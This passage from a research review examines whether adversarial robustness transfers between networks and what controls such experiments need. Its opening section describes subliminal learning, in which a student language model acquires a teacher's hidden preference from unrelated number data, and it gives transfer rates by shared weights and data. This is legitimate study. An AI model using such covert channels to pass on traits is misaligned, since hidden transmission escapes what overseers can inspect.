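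### A similar experiment on language models

Researchers have run an experiment of this kind on a different property, subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. For example, a student model trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher that favours bears starts to favour bears too. Earlier results had suggested that teacher and student must share starting weights for this to happen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights and the training data separately in two families of models.

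For each student, they trained matched controls on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's. "Different data" means the same texts in another order for Pythia and a different collection of texts for OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 86% |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 37% |
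| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 48% |
| Both different | 19% | 37% |

Every row had far more such students than random shuffling of the results would produce, so shared starting weights were not necessary. They did seem to help in Pythia, where the typical effect was also larger with shared starting weights. In OLMo, sharing the data helped more. Comparing "same model" with "different model" would not have shown any of this. Likewise, a few failed transfers of robustness between networks with different starting weights would not prove that shared weights are necessary.

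Tang and colleagues also found that transfer strength could change greatly when teacher and student swapped roles, so the crossed experiment should run every pair in both directions.

### What the controls rule out

A non-robust source can rule out regularisation as the explanation only if it matches the robust source in everything except robustness. An ordinarily trained network does not quite match, because adversarial training also shows a network many more altered pictures. A better control would be a network trained for just as long on pictures with random noise of the same size as the attacks. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues used an equivalent control, a placebo teacher trained on similar documents that never mentioned animals. Such controls matter because Shao and colleagues found that a conventional transformer made a ResNet almost as robust to very small attacks as a robust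 teacher did.

When robustness is transferred through a weight update, the experimenter should also test a random update of the same length, a control that the robot-policy study lacked. A random vector spread evenly across the network would be too weak a control, because real updates change some layers more than others. A better control shuffles the values of the real update within each layer, which preserves the size of the change in each layer and destroys only its pattern. Zhang and colleagues matched the total length of two updates in one comparison, but they note that the updates still differed in direction and in how they were distributed across layers.

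Matching networks on clean accuracy guards against one looking robust because it classifies so few images correctly. *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026) shows that comparisons without this control can be badly misleading. Wünsch adversarially trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, retrained its last layer on CIFAR-100, and measured the smallest change that a 40-step PGD attack needed to fool it. He reports the median over the images that each network classified correctly without an attack.

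| Network on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Median change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.6% | 0.002 |
| Transfer from CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 0.028 |
| Adversarial training on CIFAR-100 | 52.8% | 0.018 |

Measured by the median, the transfer closed 163% of the gap. But at a budget of 0.018, the adversarially trained network still classifies about 26% of all test pictures correctly, half of the 52.8% it gets right without an attack, while the transferred network cannot exceed 10.5% at any budget. The median counted only correctly classified pictures, which was meant to make networks of different accuracy comparable, but this left the transferred network with a small set of pictures that were probably easy.

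In another of Wünsch's transfers, the clean accuracies were nearly equal. He took a robust seven-layer network trained on MNIST digits, kept the first two layers and retrained the other five on EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters. Clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training and 85.9% for adversarial training. The median change needed to fool the network was 0.270, compared with 0.070 for ordinary training and 0.415 for adversarial training, so the transfer closed 58% of the gap. When he kept only the first layer, the median fell to 0.070. This is much better evidence that robustness can help with new labels, although the experiment did not include a transfer from a non-robust network or use an attack stronger than PGD.

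Every model needs a new attack because the error from reusing an old one varies between models. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, testing with patches made for the undefended policy overstated the success of the policies with the Spatial update by 14.6 points on Goal and 34.0 on Long. Errors of that size would distort the regression slopes. The group remade the patches with 50,000 optimisation steps, the same number as in the original attack, and that number is a fair standard for the crossed experiment.

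The attacker should also try adversarial examples made for the source, since the target may have inherited its weaknesses. This check takes little compute. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, examples made with plain PGD transferred between robust classifiers about as well as those from the strongest specialised method in the comparison.

### Relabelling the same pictures

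Relabelling a dataset changes only the labels, whereas switching to a new dataset changes the pictures too. When Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves, for example, the second half had both new classes and new pictures.

The ten CIFAR-10 classes can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and each division gives a two-class task on the same pictures. Suppose the source network is trained on one of these tasks. If the names of the groups don't matter, 25 of the other divisions agree with it on 80% of the pictures and the remaining 100 agree on 60%. An experimenter can then transfer robustness from the source to many targets in each set. The transfer should close a smaller share of the gap on the targets with 60% agreement if robustness is bound to the labels, and the same share in both sets if robustness is portable. Resolution, contrast and other properties of the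 pictures cannot explain a difference between the sets, because every task uses the same pictures.

Some divisions are harder than others, so each target needs its own R₀ and R_A. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because features that recognise the ten kinds of object help with every division. A harder version would use a label that has little to do with objects, such as whether the left half of the picture is brighter than the right. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the difference in average brightness by at most 16/255, so the true rule withstands every attack on pictures whose halves differ by more than that. Counting these pictures gives a minimum for the robust accuracy that the task allows.

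Relabelling changes the labels but not the pictures, which are also part of the task. Ding and colleagues' contrast experiment complements it by changing the pictures while keeping the labels.

### Synthetic data with a known optimum

For real images, nobody knows the highest robust accuracy a task allows. The usual substitute is robust accuracy after adversarial training, which depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and the skill of the person who trains it. If that training goes badly, it lowers this baseline and makes the transfer look better than it is.

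The robust Bayes classifier reaches the optimum, and *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines it for any known distribution. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proves that finding this classifier is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the distribution, so no efficient general method is known. The paper also notes that some distributions are exceptions.

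Gaussian clouds like those in Kumano's experiments are one exception, because their best possible robust accuracy can be calculated. In the example with mean (2, 0.5), it is 87.1%, while the rule that is most accurate without an attacker has a robust accuracy of almost zero. If a source passes on only the first coordinate, robust accuracy is 84.1%, so the transfer closes 97% of the gap between the two. If a researcher had replaced the optimum with the result of a poorly executed adversarial training run that reached only 80%, the share would have been 105%, and the transfer would have seemed to beat adversarial training.

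*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) already uses Gaussian data to score pretrained networks. It feeds the network random points from two Gaussian clouds as if they were images, then finds the best robust linear classifier for the resulting features. The score compares the trade-off between accuracy and safety margin in the features with the known trade-off in the original data. For several vision transformers, the score matched how well linear probes performed on real tasks.

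The method can't measure robustness transfer without changes, for two reasons. The margins are distances between features, so they don't measure how far an attacker could move those features by altering the input. The original clouds are also equally wide in every direction. In that case ordinary training is already just as robust, so there is no gap for a transfer to close. A transfer experiment needs clouds that are wider in some directions than in others, like Kumano's.

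Synthetic data let us determine the ceiling on robustness, but random clouds of points look nothing like photographs, so results on them may not hold for real images. A result that holds on both kinds of data would be more convincing than a result on just one.

### Which comparisons exist

The table sorts the main transfer experiments by what differed between source and target. "None" means that no study cited above made the comparison, though others may have.

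| Difference between source and target | Studies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, with the same labels | Alhamoud and colleagues; Nern and colleagues | Adversarial training on the unseen domains |
| Labels, with similar pictures | Shafahi and colleagues; Wünsch | Attacks stronger than PGD |
| Labels, with identical pictures | Artificial examples only | A test on real pictures |
| Architecture, on the same task | Ilyas and colleagues; Shao and colleagues | For gradient matching, a conventional teacher with the robust teacher's architecture |
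| Starting weights alone | None | A direct comparison of shared and different weights |
| Task, with shared starting weights | Zhang and colleagues | A random update and a non-robust source |
| Task and architecture together | Chan and colleagues | Stronger attacks on the student of the digit network |
| Domain distance crossed with model distance | None | The whole experiment |

The robot-policy study also varied the attack, and each transferred update had the same strengths and weaknesses as the defence it came from. Generic regularisation would not easily explain such a specific pattern, so something about the source defence must have carried over.

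Of the studies above, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* comes closest to a crossed design. It combines every pretrained network, five of them robust, with two forms of adversarial training, three ways of fine-tuning and all six datasets. Starting from a robust network helped less as the network received more adversarial training on the target task. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best result from a robust pretrained network ranked ninth out of 80.

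That design cannot separate the four hypotheses, because every target was adversarially trained and nobody measured what the source contributed without that training. The study also does not measure the distance between datasets, and five of the six contain ordinary photographs.

Some of the missing comparisons would take little work. Zhang and colleagues already have the source updates and the target policies, so adding a shuffled update to each policy would require no training, only new patches and another 500 attempts per suite.
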